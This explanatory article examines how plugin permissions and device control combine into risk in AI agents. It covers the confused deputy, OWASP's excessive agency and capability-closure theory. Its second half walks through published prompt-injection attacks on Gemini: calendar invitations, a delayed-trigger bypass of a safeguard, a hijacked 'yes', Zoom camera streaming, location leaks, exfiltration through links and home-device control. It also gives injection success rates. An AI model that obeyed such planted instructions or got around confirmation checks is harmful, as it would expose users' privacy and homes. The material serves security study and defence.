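# Combined risk from plugin permissions and autonomous device control in AI agents

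## What do plugins, permissions and device control mean in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions in a loop, using tools. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, it can send an email, move an appointment or switch on the heating. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, acknowledges that the field has no settled definition. The shortest one in circulation, from the programmer Simon Willison, is that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition.

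A plugin is any add-on that gives an agent new instructions or actions. Plugins include connectors to services such as a calendar, tool servers (programs that offer the agent a menu of actions), paired phones or cameras, and skills. A tool is an executable program with defined arguments, such as "send this text to this number". A skill is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads and follows. The model still chooses which tools to use as it follows a skill, so the same skill can lead to different actions depending on the task, the model and any other text in the model's context, as Pirch and colleagues point out. Reading a skill before installing it is therefore not enough to predict what the agent will do with it.

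A permission is a lasting grant, given once by the user, that lets a program use a resource such as the camera, location or messages. An approval is consent to a single action just before it happens, and an agent's autonomy is the extent to which it acts without approvals. Device control is an agent's operation of a phone, computer or home appliance, either through commands or by using the screen as a person would. An agent's capability set is everything it can do in one session with all its plugins and permissions taken together. Combined risks are those that exist only when two or more items in that set are present together.

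### Once round the loop

For example, a personal assistant on a phone might have a calendar plugin, a messaging plugin and access to the phone's location. The user types, "How far am I from my three o'clock meeting?"

The software around the model, usually called the runtime or harness, combines the user's message, the recent conversation, any stored information about the user and a description of every available tool into a prompt. The model reads the prompt and returns structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as a calendar lookup for three o'clock today. The model has no direct access to the phone, so the runtime parses the request, calls the calendar plugin and appends the result to a running list of messages. The model reads the updated list and requests the phone's location, which the runtime also fetches and appends. On the third pass, the list contains an address and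 the phone's location, and the model writes the answer. Pirch and colleagues describe the same cycle with an example involving a weather forecast and a spreadsheet. The cycle stops when the model signals that the task is complete or when the runtime reaches its step limit.

That running list mixes text from sources that are not equally trustworthy. The user wrote the question, a plugin's developer wrote the tool descriptions, and whoever sent the meeting invitation wrote the calendar entry. All the agents that Pirch and colleagues tested put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context like this. Depending on the settings, the user may see only the final reply and not the tool calls or their results, which can contain private data.

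Nothing in the request called for a message to anyone. The messaging plugin was on the menu all the same, at every pass.

### Three layers of authority

Suppose that on the third pass the model also requests a text message telling the meeting's organiser the user's current location, and the runtime sends it. Whether that message was authorised depends on whose authority we mean.

The operating system controls what the app as a whole may reach. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that phone makers built this layer to contain apps by unknown developers, so each app runs in its own enclosure and needs permissions to reach anything sensitive outside it. The user granted the assistant location and messaging permissions when setting it up, so the operating system allows the action. It may be unable to tell which plugin made a request.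 Li and colleagues report that plugins in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects a model to local files and messaging services, run in the same process as the central gateway and inherit its privileges.

Inside the app, the runtime determines which tools the model may call and what a plugin or command may do. Pirch and colleagues compare the runtime to a kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to resources, and the model to an untrusted user. Google's Android Developers guide *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* also treats the model's tools and the app's Android permissions as separate things to restrict. In the example, the runtime has no reason to refuse the call because the user installed the messaging plugin, its send function is one of the tools the model may call, and the call is well formed.

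The remaining layer is the task. The user asked for a distance, and nothing in that request covers telling the organiser where they are.

| Layer | Who sets it | Question at issue | Texting the location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The user, through the phone's permission prompts | Does the app hold the location and messaging permissions? | Passes |
| Agent software | The developer and the user, through plugins and settings | May the model call the send function with these arguments? | Passes |
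| Task | The user, in the request | Does this action belong to what the user asked for? | Fails |

The task layer often has no enforcement behind it. The operating system and the runtime can both mechanically check an action against a stored list, but the task exists only as a sentence in the message list, and only the model's reading of that sentence connects it to the action. A developer can add written rules, such as never sharing a location unasked, but they work only if the model follows them, and Pirch and colleagues warn that later text can override them.

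The layers are easy to confuse. Android Developers, for example, gives the common advice that the model should act with the individual user's own permissions, so that it can do nothing the user could not do. This is sound protection against an assistant that opens other people's files, but it doesn't stop one from texting the user's location without being asked, because the user is allowed to send that text to anyone. The same guidance recommends a confirmation dialog before an app sends messages. This does check the action against the user's wishes, though deciding when to require confirmation is harder.

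Programs were permitted to do things their users didn't want long before AI agents existed. Li and colleagues observe that desktop systems have always given people enough privilege to do serious damage, assuming that most users act in good faith, that fear of consequences deters many of the rest, and that humans act fairly slowly. An agent uses the same privileges much faster than a person can.

### Hostile text and the confused deputy

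Indirect prompt injection is one way to cause the unwanted message. Someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. In the running example, the organiser puts an instruction in the invitation's notes for any assistant that reads them to report the user's position.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues showed that a third party with no access to the system could steer the model by planting text where it was likely to look. The text can sit on a web page until a search turns it up, or the attacker can email it directly. A short first instruction can also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. On a phone, anyone who can send the user an invitation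 can get text into the message list.

The model does not simply treat the notes as information, because it has no enforced separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far, and instructions and data are both just text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains how this differs from SQL injection, a comparison many security professionals find natural. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the form's contents as a command. Developers can make prompt injection harder by marking untrusted text or training models to give it less weight, but David C thinks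 there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix it as completely as SQL injection.

He proposes thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it by someone who lacks that authority. The phrase comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, the program that translates source code, had permission to write in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing data, although the user had no authority to do so.

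Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the system that housed it, and no way to keep them apart. He notes that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company added the extra permission. Adding a plugin to a working assistant can introduce a fault in much the same way.

Hardy proposed replacing the file name passed to the compiler with a reference that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it, so that the user's authority and the system's could not get mixed up. David C argues that this approach cannot fix a language model, because it is "inherently confusable", and that designers should assume an attacker who reaches the model can reach every tool it can call. This argument is about the model, so it leaves room for controls in the software that executes the model's requests. The Frontier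 Model Forum recommends such controls, placed where manipulated text cannot override them.

### Excessive agency

The best-known classification of these weaknesses comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets a system take damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever made the model go wrong. It gives three root causes:

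- **Excessive functionality:** the agent has functions that the system does not need. A developer wants an agent to read documents, and the chosen plugin can also modify and delete them.
- **Excessive permissions:** a plugin has more access to other systems than it needs. A plugin meant to read one user's documents connects through an account that can open everybody's.
- **Excessive autonomy:** high-impact actions go ahead without independent verification or approval. A plugin deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

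The OWASP (2026) edition of the list, published in August, keeps the same three causes and moves excessive agency from sixth place to third, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports.

OWASP illustrates the separate causes with an assistant that summarises a user's incoming mail through a plugin that can also send mail. A malicious email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could have stopped the attack in any one of three ways: using a plugin that only reads mail, connecting to the mail service with read-only access, or requiring the user to review each draft and press "send".

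Combined risk from plugin permissions and device control arises when an agent has both excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Broad permissions do less harm when a person reviews each sensitive action, and an unsupervised agent can do little damage if it has no access to anything. An unsupervised agent with broad permissions can read the user's location and send it elsewhere before anyone knows.

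OWASP's test is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant than to its mail summariser. The summariser never needs to send anything, so its send function is plainly surplus. The phone assistant needs calendar, location and messaging access, each for some ordinary request, so none of the three looks excessive on its own. They are excessive only when all three are available during a task that needs two of them, and a formal account of why this matters has to cover the whole set.

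### Three origins of harm

OWASP's definition deliberately leaves open what made the model misbehave, but the cause matters a good deal to someone choosing defences. The text message with the user's location could have had any of these causes.

The organiser may have planted an instruction in the invitation. An attacker can write this kind of hostile content without access to the phone or the agent's software. Its effect can also be delayed. The Frontier Model Forum describes memory poisoning, in which an attacker gradually alters what an agent has stored so that its behaviour changes in later sessions.

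A plugin may also be hostile, either because its developer built it that way or because someone tampered with it later. The Forum notes that such a plugin can run malicious code, and that any text it returns goes straight into the model's context, where it can act as a prompt injection.

There may also have been no attack. The model may have inferred that an organiser would want to know where a guest was, as a considerate human assistant might. The Forum describes this as an agent trying to fulfil a benign request in a way the user did not intend. Li and colleagues add more ordinary causes, including faulty tools, bad configuration and recovery routines that repeat an action after circumstances have changed.

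At the operating-system level, all of these can look identical, since the same app used the same permissions to send the same message. The defences against them hardly overlap. Vetting plugins does not stop a hostile invitation, and a filter for planted instructions does not help when the model has guessed wrong. Limiting what the agent can reach and requiring approval before it acts are the measures that help somewhat whatever the cause.

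### Threat models, likelihood and impact

A threat model is a structured account of what needs protecting, who or what threatens it, by which routes, and how serious each route is. Security engineers commonly divide what needs protecting into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and Li and colleagues apply these categories to agents. Confidentiality fails when private information reaches the wrong people, integrity fails when an agent changes data or takes actions without authority, and availability fails when the system stops serving its user. The unwanted text message breaches confidentiality because it discloses a location, and integrity because nobody requested it.

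The seriousness of a risk depends on its likelihood and impact. Likelihood is the chance that a given harm occurs over a stated period or amount of use, and impact is how bad the harm is if it occurs. Likelihood is harder to estimate, and counting past incidents can mislead. The 2026 OWASP list ranks prompt injection first, although recorded incidents alone would not have put it there. According to OWASP, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, teams work hard to block injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That explanation is plausible, but it means the ranking rests partly on practitioners' judgement.

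An attack's impact depends heavily on what the agent can reach. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, a single injection does little inside a tightly enclosed agent but leaks data from one with broad access to files and stored credentials. A new plugin can change either the likelihood or the impact of an attack. On the phone, the calendar plugin raises the likelihood because it lets outsiders put text in front of the model, and the messaging plugin raises the impact because it lets the agent send the location out. Reviewing each permission separately can miss this combined risk, since the calendar plugin has no outgoing channel and location access brings in no text from outsiders.

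## Why can a set of harmless permissions be dangerous together?

Security researchers met this problem on Android phones long before language models could use tools. In 2009 William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel published Kirin, a tool that compared the permissions an app requested at installation with a short list of forbidden combinations. One rule rejected any app that requested the phone's location, internet access and permission to start when the phone did. A weather app might reasonably need any one of these, but an app with all three can track its users in the background and report their movements.

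Kirin examined one app at a time, so two apps could split a forbidden combination of permissions between them and both pass. Android lets apps send each other messages, called Intents. *COVERT* (Bagheri, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways to abuse this. Malicious apps can collude by pooling their permissions. A malicious app can also use a vulnerable one as a confused deputy. In the paper's example, an app without permission to make calls sends an Intent to an app that has it, and the second app dials a premium-rate number without checking where the request came from.

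COVERT is also the name of their tool, which looks for such cases across a set of apps. It models each app from its compiled code and its manifest, the file that lists the app's permissions and the messages it accepts. The model includes any route by which an outside message could reach a protected function without a permission check. COVERT then combines the models with a formal description of Android's rules and searches exhaustively, up to a fixed size, for an interaction that breaks a security property. Bagheri and colleagues ran it on more than 500 real apps and found vulnerabilities in bundles of popular ones.

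*MR-Droid* (Liu, Cai and colleagues) describes an example very close to the phone assistant's unwanted text. App A reads the location and puts it in an Intent that names no recipient. App B accepts such Intents and sends their contents by SMS. A tool that looks at each app alone has to flag both, because some other app might intercept A's message and some other app might send texts through B. An earlier tool of this kind flagged over 97% of the apps it examined, which gives little help in deciding what to remove. *MR-Droid* instead identifies which apps could exchange messages. Its analysis of 11,996 apps and 13 million pairs found previously unknown pairs that leaked passwords or extended each other's access to location and the network.

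Following the data in this way removes many false alarms. *Identifying Mobile Inter-App Communication Risks* (Elish, Cai and colleagues, 2018) reported four times fewer warnings on 197 communicating pairs than a method that used only permissions. *Collusive Data Leak and More* (Bosu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 110,150 apps and found that over 99% of the links between them carried no sensitive data. Just 62 sending apps accounted for almost 1.8 million links that passed data to apps without permission to read it. On Android, then, most combinations that look dangerous are not in use, and a few apps create many of the risky links.

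### When a language model joins the parts

These tools work because an analyst can read how two apps connect before either one runs. App A's code builds the message, app B's manifest lists the messages it accepts, and the operating system matches the two by fixed rules.

The phone assistant has no such record. Its location and messaging tools don't refer to each other, and their developers may not know of each other. The model connects the tools when it reads a location in its message list and writes it into the arguments of a send call. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent skills that borrows MR-Droid's pairwise method, treats this as the main difference from Android. An operating system passes messages deterministically, but a language model's behaviour varies with the prompt, the available skills and the model used. Some models in the study attempted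 a harmful sequence of actions that others refused.

The older methods are harder to apply to agents for two reasons. First, two Android apps can combine only if their messages match, so most pairs never interact, but in an agent with one shared context, anything one tool returns is available as input to every other tool. Second, there is no code between the tools for a data-flow analysis to follow. Someone vetting plugins before installation therefore has to judge each one by what it can do, much as Kirin did, and will probably get too many warnings, as Kirin did.

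### Capability hypergraphs

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses a capability hypergraph to model what a set of abilities makes possible. Each node stands for an ability, such as reading the location, or, in some cases, an outcome. An arc runs from a set of preconditions S to a set of effects T. It fires only when every member of S is present, and it then adds every member of T.

In an ordinary graph, an arrow from one node to another means that the first alone is enough to produce the second. In the location example, an arrow from "read location" to "location disclosed" would be false, because reading a location doesn't disclose it to anyone. An arrow from "send message" would also be false, because sending a message doesn't by itself disclose the location. Including both arrows would mark every app with either permission as dangerous, but omitting them would hide the danger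 of having both. Spera acknowledges that an artificial node for "has both" gets around this, but that node isn't an ability that any plugin supplies.

The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything that A eventually makes available. It is built by starting with A and adding the effects of every arc whose preconditions are all in the set. Those effects may complete the preconditions of other arcs, so the step repeats until it adds nothing new.

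The phone assistant example has three nodes: "read location", "send message" and "location disclosed". A single arc leads from the first two together to the third, which is the forbidden outcome.

| Starting set A | First pass | cl(A) | Forbidden outcome reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {read location} | "Send message" is missing, so the arc does not fire | {read location} | No |
| {send message} | "Read location" is missing, so the arc does not fire | {send message} | No |
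| {read location, send message} | Both are present, so the arc fires | {read location, send message, location disclosed} | Yes |

Computing a closure takes little computing time. Spera's algorithm counts the preconditions each arc still lacks, lowers the count each time one is met, and fires the arc when the count reaches zero. With n abilities, m arcs and at most k preconditions per arc, the number of steps grows in proportion to n + mk. An assistant with 50 abilities and 200 arcs of up to four preconditions each would need roughly 850 elementary steps, so its software could repeat the check every time the user installs a plugin.

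### The non-compositionality theorem

Spera defines a set of abilities as safe if its closure contains no forbidden outcome. His central theorem is that two sets can each be safe while their union is unsafe. He proves it with a single example which, like the table above, has two abilities, one forbidden outcome and one arc that needs both abilities.

The proof depends on the joint precondition. In an ordinary graph, every path to a forbidden outcome starts from a single node. If the union of two sets contains that node, at least one of the sets already contained it and was unsafe on its own, so combining safe sets never creates a danger.

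Removing capabilities from a safe set can't make it unsafe, because the smaller set can't reach anything the original couldn't. Every unsafe set therefore contains at least one minimal unsafe set, meaning one that becomes safe if it loses any one member. The pair {read location, send message} is an example. Given a full list of these minimal sets, an agent's software could vet a new plugin by checking whether the agent's resulting set of capabilities would contain any of them.

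A minimal unsafe set can contain more than two permissions. Suppose that the messaging plugin can write only to a number that the agent supplies, and that the calendar is the agent's only source of numbers. One arc now runs from {read calendar} to {organiser's number}, and another from {organiser's number, read location, send message} to {location disclosed}. If the agent starts with the calendar, location and messaging permissions, the first pass adds the organiser's number and the second adds the disclosure. Removing any one of the three permissions prevents the disclosure. A checker that compared permissions two at a time would approve all three pairs and miss the danger.

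The full list of minimal unsafe sets can also become very long. If a forbidden outcome needs twenty ingredients and each has its own pair of abilities, either of which can supply it, there are 2²⁰ such sets, or just over a million. Checking one particular set of plugins is still quick, because it requires computing only one closure.

Spera concludes that checking components individually cannot guarantee the safety of the whole system, however carefully people design the components. This is a little too strong, because a platform could choose a list of abilities that are safe all together, then check each plugin individually and admit it only if all its abilities are on the list. Any combination of admitted plugins would be safe, because its abilities would be a subset of a safe set. But the list would have to leave out at least one ability from every dangerous combination. For the phone assistant,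 that would mean either blocking location access for all plugins or blocking messaging for all of them.

The mathematics is old, and Spera notes that security researchers have studied for decades how privileges combine. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), shows that his framework is equivalent to a simple rule language from database research, in which every rule has the form "if all of these hold, then that holds". The location arc becomes the rule that an agent with "read location" and "send message" also has "location disclosed". This equivalence is useful in practice because database researchers already have methods for updating such results when one rule changes, without starting again.

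Two other claims in Spera's first paper fail when checked by hand. He claims that the gain from adding an ability never grows as the starting set gets larger. In his own three-node example, adding the second ability to an empty set gains one item, but adding it when the first is already present gains two, the ability and the forbidden outcome. He also claims that deciding whether a set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. But the definition provides a fast method, which is to compute the closure of the set and then compute it again with each member removed in turn. The non-compositionality theorem depends on neither claim, so it still holds. Independent checking matters more than usual here because Spera is the paper's only author, he works at a company called Minerva CQ, and the paper states that a provisional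 patent protects its methods.

### Approval as one more precondition

Spera's framework has no separate place for a user's consent. The step that follows is an addition to it, not one of his results.

User approval can be modeled as a node that is required before the agent can send anything. The arc then runs from {read location, send message, user approves this message} to {location disclosed}. If the agent has location and messaging permissions but no approval, the arc does not fire, and the closure contains nothing forbidden. If the developer or the user switches off the confirmation step, approval is no longer a precondition, and the two permissions are enough to fire the arc. The permissions are the same in both configurations, so a review that listed only permissions would not distinguish them.

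OWASP lists excessive permissions and excessive autonomy among the causes of excessive agency. Excessive permissions give an agent more capabilities to start with, and excessive autonomy removes conditions, such as human approval, that must be met before it acts. Either can make a forbidden outcome possible, so an inventory of plugins has to record which actions need approval as well as what each plugin can do.

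The approval node gives protection only if the agent can't produce the approval itself. Suppose the assistant also has device control and can tap buttons on the screen, including the one that confirms a message. This adds an arc from {control screen} to {user approves this message}, although the user has approved nothing. A first pass then adds the false approval, and a second adds the disclosure. A designer can prevent this by putting the confirmation somewhere the agent can't reach.

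Approvals don't fit the framework perfectly because an ability stays in a closure once it is there, which suits a permission but not consent to a single action. If the node meant only "user approves messages", one tap would authorise every later message in the model, like an "always allow" setting. The node has to refer to a particular message and recipient, and a real assistant would need a new one each time. Petri nets, an older formalism that Spera mentions, might represent one-off approvals more naturally because firing a step uses up its inputs. Neither formalism can show whether the user read the message before tapping.

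### How far the argument reaches

If an analyst leaves an arc out of the closure, a dangerous set of permissions can look safe. For example, a calendar plugin that can invite guests can also send out a location by putting it in the title of an invitation. An analyst who thinks of the plugin as a scheduling tool may never draw that arc, but a language model could find the route. Arcs that are too broad make safe sets look dangerous, and the Android studies suggest how many needless warnings can result.

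The list of forbidden outcomes is harder to get right, because many outcomes are forbidden only some of the time. A user wants her location disclosed when she asks the assistant to tell a friend where she is, but not when she only asks how far away her meeting is. The starting set and the arc are the same in both cases, so the closure is too. The framework doesn't include the task unless someone adds a node for it. Applied strictly, it would classify as dangerous every assistant that can both read a location and send messages, including those that people use happily every day. Approval helps because it lets the user decide, at the moment of sending, whether to disclose her location.

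The theorem also does not show how common dangerous combinations are. Wang and colleagues, who adopt Spera's framing, describe his result as a structural existence proof and set out to measure how often the failure arises in real plugin registries.

Spera examined 900 trajectories (records of the steps an agent takes through a task) from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench. In 42.6% of them, he found at least one conjunctive dependency, a step that needed two or more earlier abilities together. The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

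The 42.6% figure measures how often tools depend on each other, not how often their combinations are dangerous, and most such dependencies are presumably part of useful work. Spera's example is a travel assistant that needs a customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search before it can find the best combined price. He did not count forbidden outcomes, and he says the results do not show "that any particular production safety incident occurred". The figure supports the view that joint preconditions are common in multi-tool work, so a safety model that ignores them leaves out much of what agents do.

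The figure is provisional even as a measure of dependency. An automated rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench. Two people labelled a tenth of the ToolBench sample by hand and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but Spera accepts that the rule could still systematically over-count or under-count. TaskBench's dependencies are more reliable because it comes with its own labelled tool graphs. The same team processed both collections, and Spera's paper lists the results of a planned replication on two others, AgentBench and Gorilla, as pending.

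Finally, the closure contains every outcome the agent could bring about, however unlikely. According to Wang and colleagues, the installed skills determine which outcomes are reachable, and whether the agent reaches them depends on the model. The closure is therefore the same for an assistant that discloses a location once in a million requests and for one that does it daily. Ranking those two risks requires probabilities, which Spera leaves largely to future work. He warns that they are harder to calculate when arcs share an upstream cause, as they would if one hijacked session were driving several tools at once.

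## How can an outsider reach a camera, a location or a home device through an assistant?

An outsider can get the user to install a hostile plugin, or put hostile text where the assistant will read it. The second method requires only an address to send the text to, so the outsider can try it without the user's cooperation.

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested hostile text on Google's Gemini web app, its mobile app and the Gemini version of Google Assistant. They attacked their own accounts in early 2025, when the assistants used models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash. They assumed an attacker with a laptop, the victim's email address and no expertise in machine learning. In most of the experiments, the attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions for the assistant in its title. In the others, the attacker sends an email or shares a document.

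The user's settings determine whether the invitation reaches the calendar. Google lets users add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user replies. Nassi and colleagues expect most users to keep the default. They add that blocking strangers would not stop a spouse, a boss or a former friend, any of whom might want to know where the user is.

### Separate sub-agents, one conversation

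In these Google assistants, a main model called the orchestrator handles the conversation with the user, splits each request into tasks and passes them to specialised sub-agents, which have their own tools. The Calendar sub-agent lists, creates and deletes events. The Google Home sub-agent operates lights, boilers and other appliances. On Android, the Utilities sub-agent opens links and apps.

Only the orchestrator could launch a sub-agent, so a hijacked Calendar sub-agent couldn't call Google Home directly. Each sub-agent also worked in a private context and returned only its output to the orchestrator.

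That output was the weak point. When a user asks about her meetings, the Calendar sub-agent has to return their titles, even if one contains an instruction. That title enters the orchestrator's conversation next to the user's words, and the orchestrator does have the authority to launch other sub-agents. The hostile instruction can therefore get through without breaking either rule.

SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), by Or Yair, one of the study's three authors, describes another safeguard, which stopped a planted instruction from immediately activating an unrelated sub-agent. The researchers got around it with delayed tool invocation, a technique Johann Rehberger had already published. They planted text instructing the orchestrator to wait until the user typed something ordinary, such as "thanks", before acting. A user who asked about her week and thanked the assistant after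 hearing her meetings would set off the attack.

### Five classes of attack

Nassi and colleagues sort 14 attack scenarios into five classes, according to how much of the system the attacker can use.

| Class | What the attacker gains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Control of the assistant's replies during one session | Gemini read out abuse and promoted a Kickstarter project |
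| Long-term memory poisoning | Influence that lasts into later sessions | Disinformation, which Rehberger had demonstrated earlier |
| Tool misuse | The tools of the sub-agent that read the hostile text | Gemini deleted a calendar event |
| Automatic agent invocation | The tools of a different sub-agent | Windows opened, and a boiler and lights came on |
| Automatic app invocation | Other apps on the phone, with their own permissions | Zoom streamed video, and a web page gave away a rough location |

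Short-term context poisoning is also the first step in all the other attacks. Tool misuse combines two abilities, reading an outsider's text and deleting events, but both belong to the calendar. In the last two classes, the combined abilities come from different sub-agents or apps.

The 14 scenarios are not all separate experiments. The researchers took the disinformation case from Rehberger's work. They also say attackers could use the email attack to build a worm that would collect contacts from stolen emails and send itself to them.

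### The camera, the location and the windows

For the camera attack, the planted instruction linked to a Zoom meeting that the attacker controlled. When the user thanked Gemini, the Utilities sub-agent opened the link and the phone launched Zoom, which joined the meeting and streamed video of the user. An email with the instruction in its subject line also worked.

Gemini needed only the ability to open links, because the user had already given Zoom camera access for her own calls. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) classifies this step as lateral movement, the security term for an attacker moving from one compromised system or program into another. It closely resembles the Android case in which one app gets another to dial a premium-rate number. A list of the assistant's own permissions would not show this step, so an accurate account of its capabilities has to include what other apps will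 do when the assistant opens a link to them.

The location attack also used a link. When Gemini opened it, the request gave the attacker's server the phone's IP address, which a server uses to send its reply. The researchers estimated the phone's location from that address. This estimate is coarse, perhaps a neighbourhood or a town, whereas GPS can often identify a building. The attack did not use the phone's location permission, so denying Gemini that permission would not have prevented it. Opening the link also started a file download.

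A link can also carry stolen data. In another experiment, Gemini put the titles of six of the user's meetings into a web address and opened it, which sent the titles to the attacker's server. Nassi and colleagues say a similar attack exfiltrated emails, but the request they describe contained only an email's subject line.

The home attacks used Google Home, which the user had connected so she could control her devices. One invitation made the assistant open the windows, and others made it turn on the boiler and the lights. The researchers consider opening the windows more serious because a burglar could climb in. Running the boiler mainly costs money, though someone who is away might not notice for days.

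These experiments show that the attacks worked on a real product, but not how reliably. Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats as high to critical, but the likelihood part of that rating is based on how few resources an attacker needs, such as equipment and preparation time, and not on a measured success rate.

### Google's response

The researchers reported their findings on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes. In June it described five layers of defence in Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025):

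- classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails, files and other content
- reminders in the prompt telling the model to keep to the user's task
- removal of suspicious links and blocking of external images
- a confirmation step for risky actions, such as deleting an event
- notices that tell users when a defence has stopped something

Nassi and colleagues say these defences were either absent or ineffective when they ran their tests. In a statement printed in their paper, Google says it extended confirmations to actions involving Workspace data, other apps and devices. It also reran the researchers' prompts, along with many variations, and says the defences held. Google describes the original scenarios as "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video.

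The researchers recommended isolating sub-agents' contexts, limiting chains of tool calls, using simple filters for suspicious input and output, and comparing what the assistant does with and without outside content. They also proposed requiring the user's confirmation before an assistant that has read outside content can launch other sub-agents. As a last resort, they recommended a countdown with a cancel button before some actions. They wanted assistants to tell users what they had done and offer a way to undo it, and they advised users to switch off sub-agents they don't need. Isolated contexts and a ban on sub-agents launching each other were already in place when the attacks succeeded, so most of the extra protection would have to come from the newer measures.

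### Attacks after the first fixes

The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes another calendar attack on Gemini, which the security company Miggo disclosed in January 2026. The attacker hid instructions in an invitation's description. When the user asked an innocent question about her schedule, Gemini summarised her private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave her a harmless answer. In many company calendars, the attacker could see the new event. Google has since fixed the flaw.

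Miggo's attack used the calendar to deliver the hostile text, obtain the private data and send that data out, so it needed no messaging plugin, browser or second app.

Yair's follow-up study, published in June 2026, used message notifications. An attacker could send a WhatsApp, Slack or text message and wait for the user to ask Gemini to read out her notifications. The original delayed trigger now failed in every attempt, so Google's fix had stopped the technique it targeted. Yair then found a way to make the assistant treat the user's "yes" to a harmless question as consent to a different action she did not know about.

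With this method, Yair again operated windows, a boiler and lights, obtained a location from an IP address and launched a Zoom video stream. He also got Gemini to save false information in its long-term memory and to schedule a daily reading of the user's recent messages, neither of which was achieved in the first study. The Zoom demonstration was partly staged, because he had set up the test phone so that a trusted web address led to a local server.

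Yair reported the attack to Google on 17 August 2025, and on 14 November Google confirmed that an improved classifier had mitigated it. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against real victims, according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*.

The user in this attack did say yes, but the hijacked model controlled the question that she heard.

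Yair argues that filters will keep failing while a single model receives trusted and untrusted instructions together, because an attacker only has to look legitimate enough. Gavish (2026), writing for Google in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". He describes a central policy engine that sets fixed rules for confirmations, links and chains of tool calls. Engineers can change these rules faster than they can retrain a model. Gavish also says that training has made Gemini better at ignoring planted instructions, but he gives no success rates.

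### How often does injection succeed?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a large public competition with 41 scenarios, some involving home automation. In each scenario, participants controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a web page, and tried to make an agent take a particular harmful action. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

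The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually have to guess. But the averages include failed attempts by beginners, so a skilled attacker might do better. The agent also had only one turn to act, so the competition did not cover the delayed trigger that worked on Gemini.

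Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes newer results from Anthropic's own July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety and testing report that accompanies the model). Anthropic used a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security firm that hosted the competition, and allowed the attacker up to 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
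|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. The card also reports no successful attacks on the model's browser agent in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero out of 129 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

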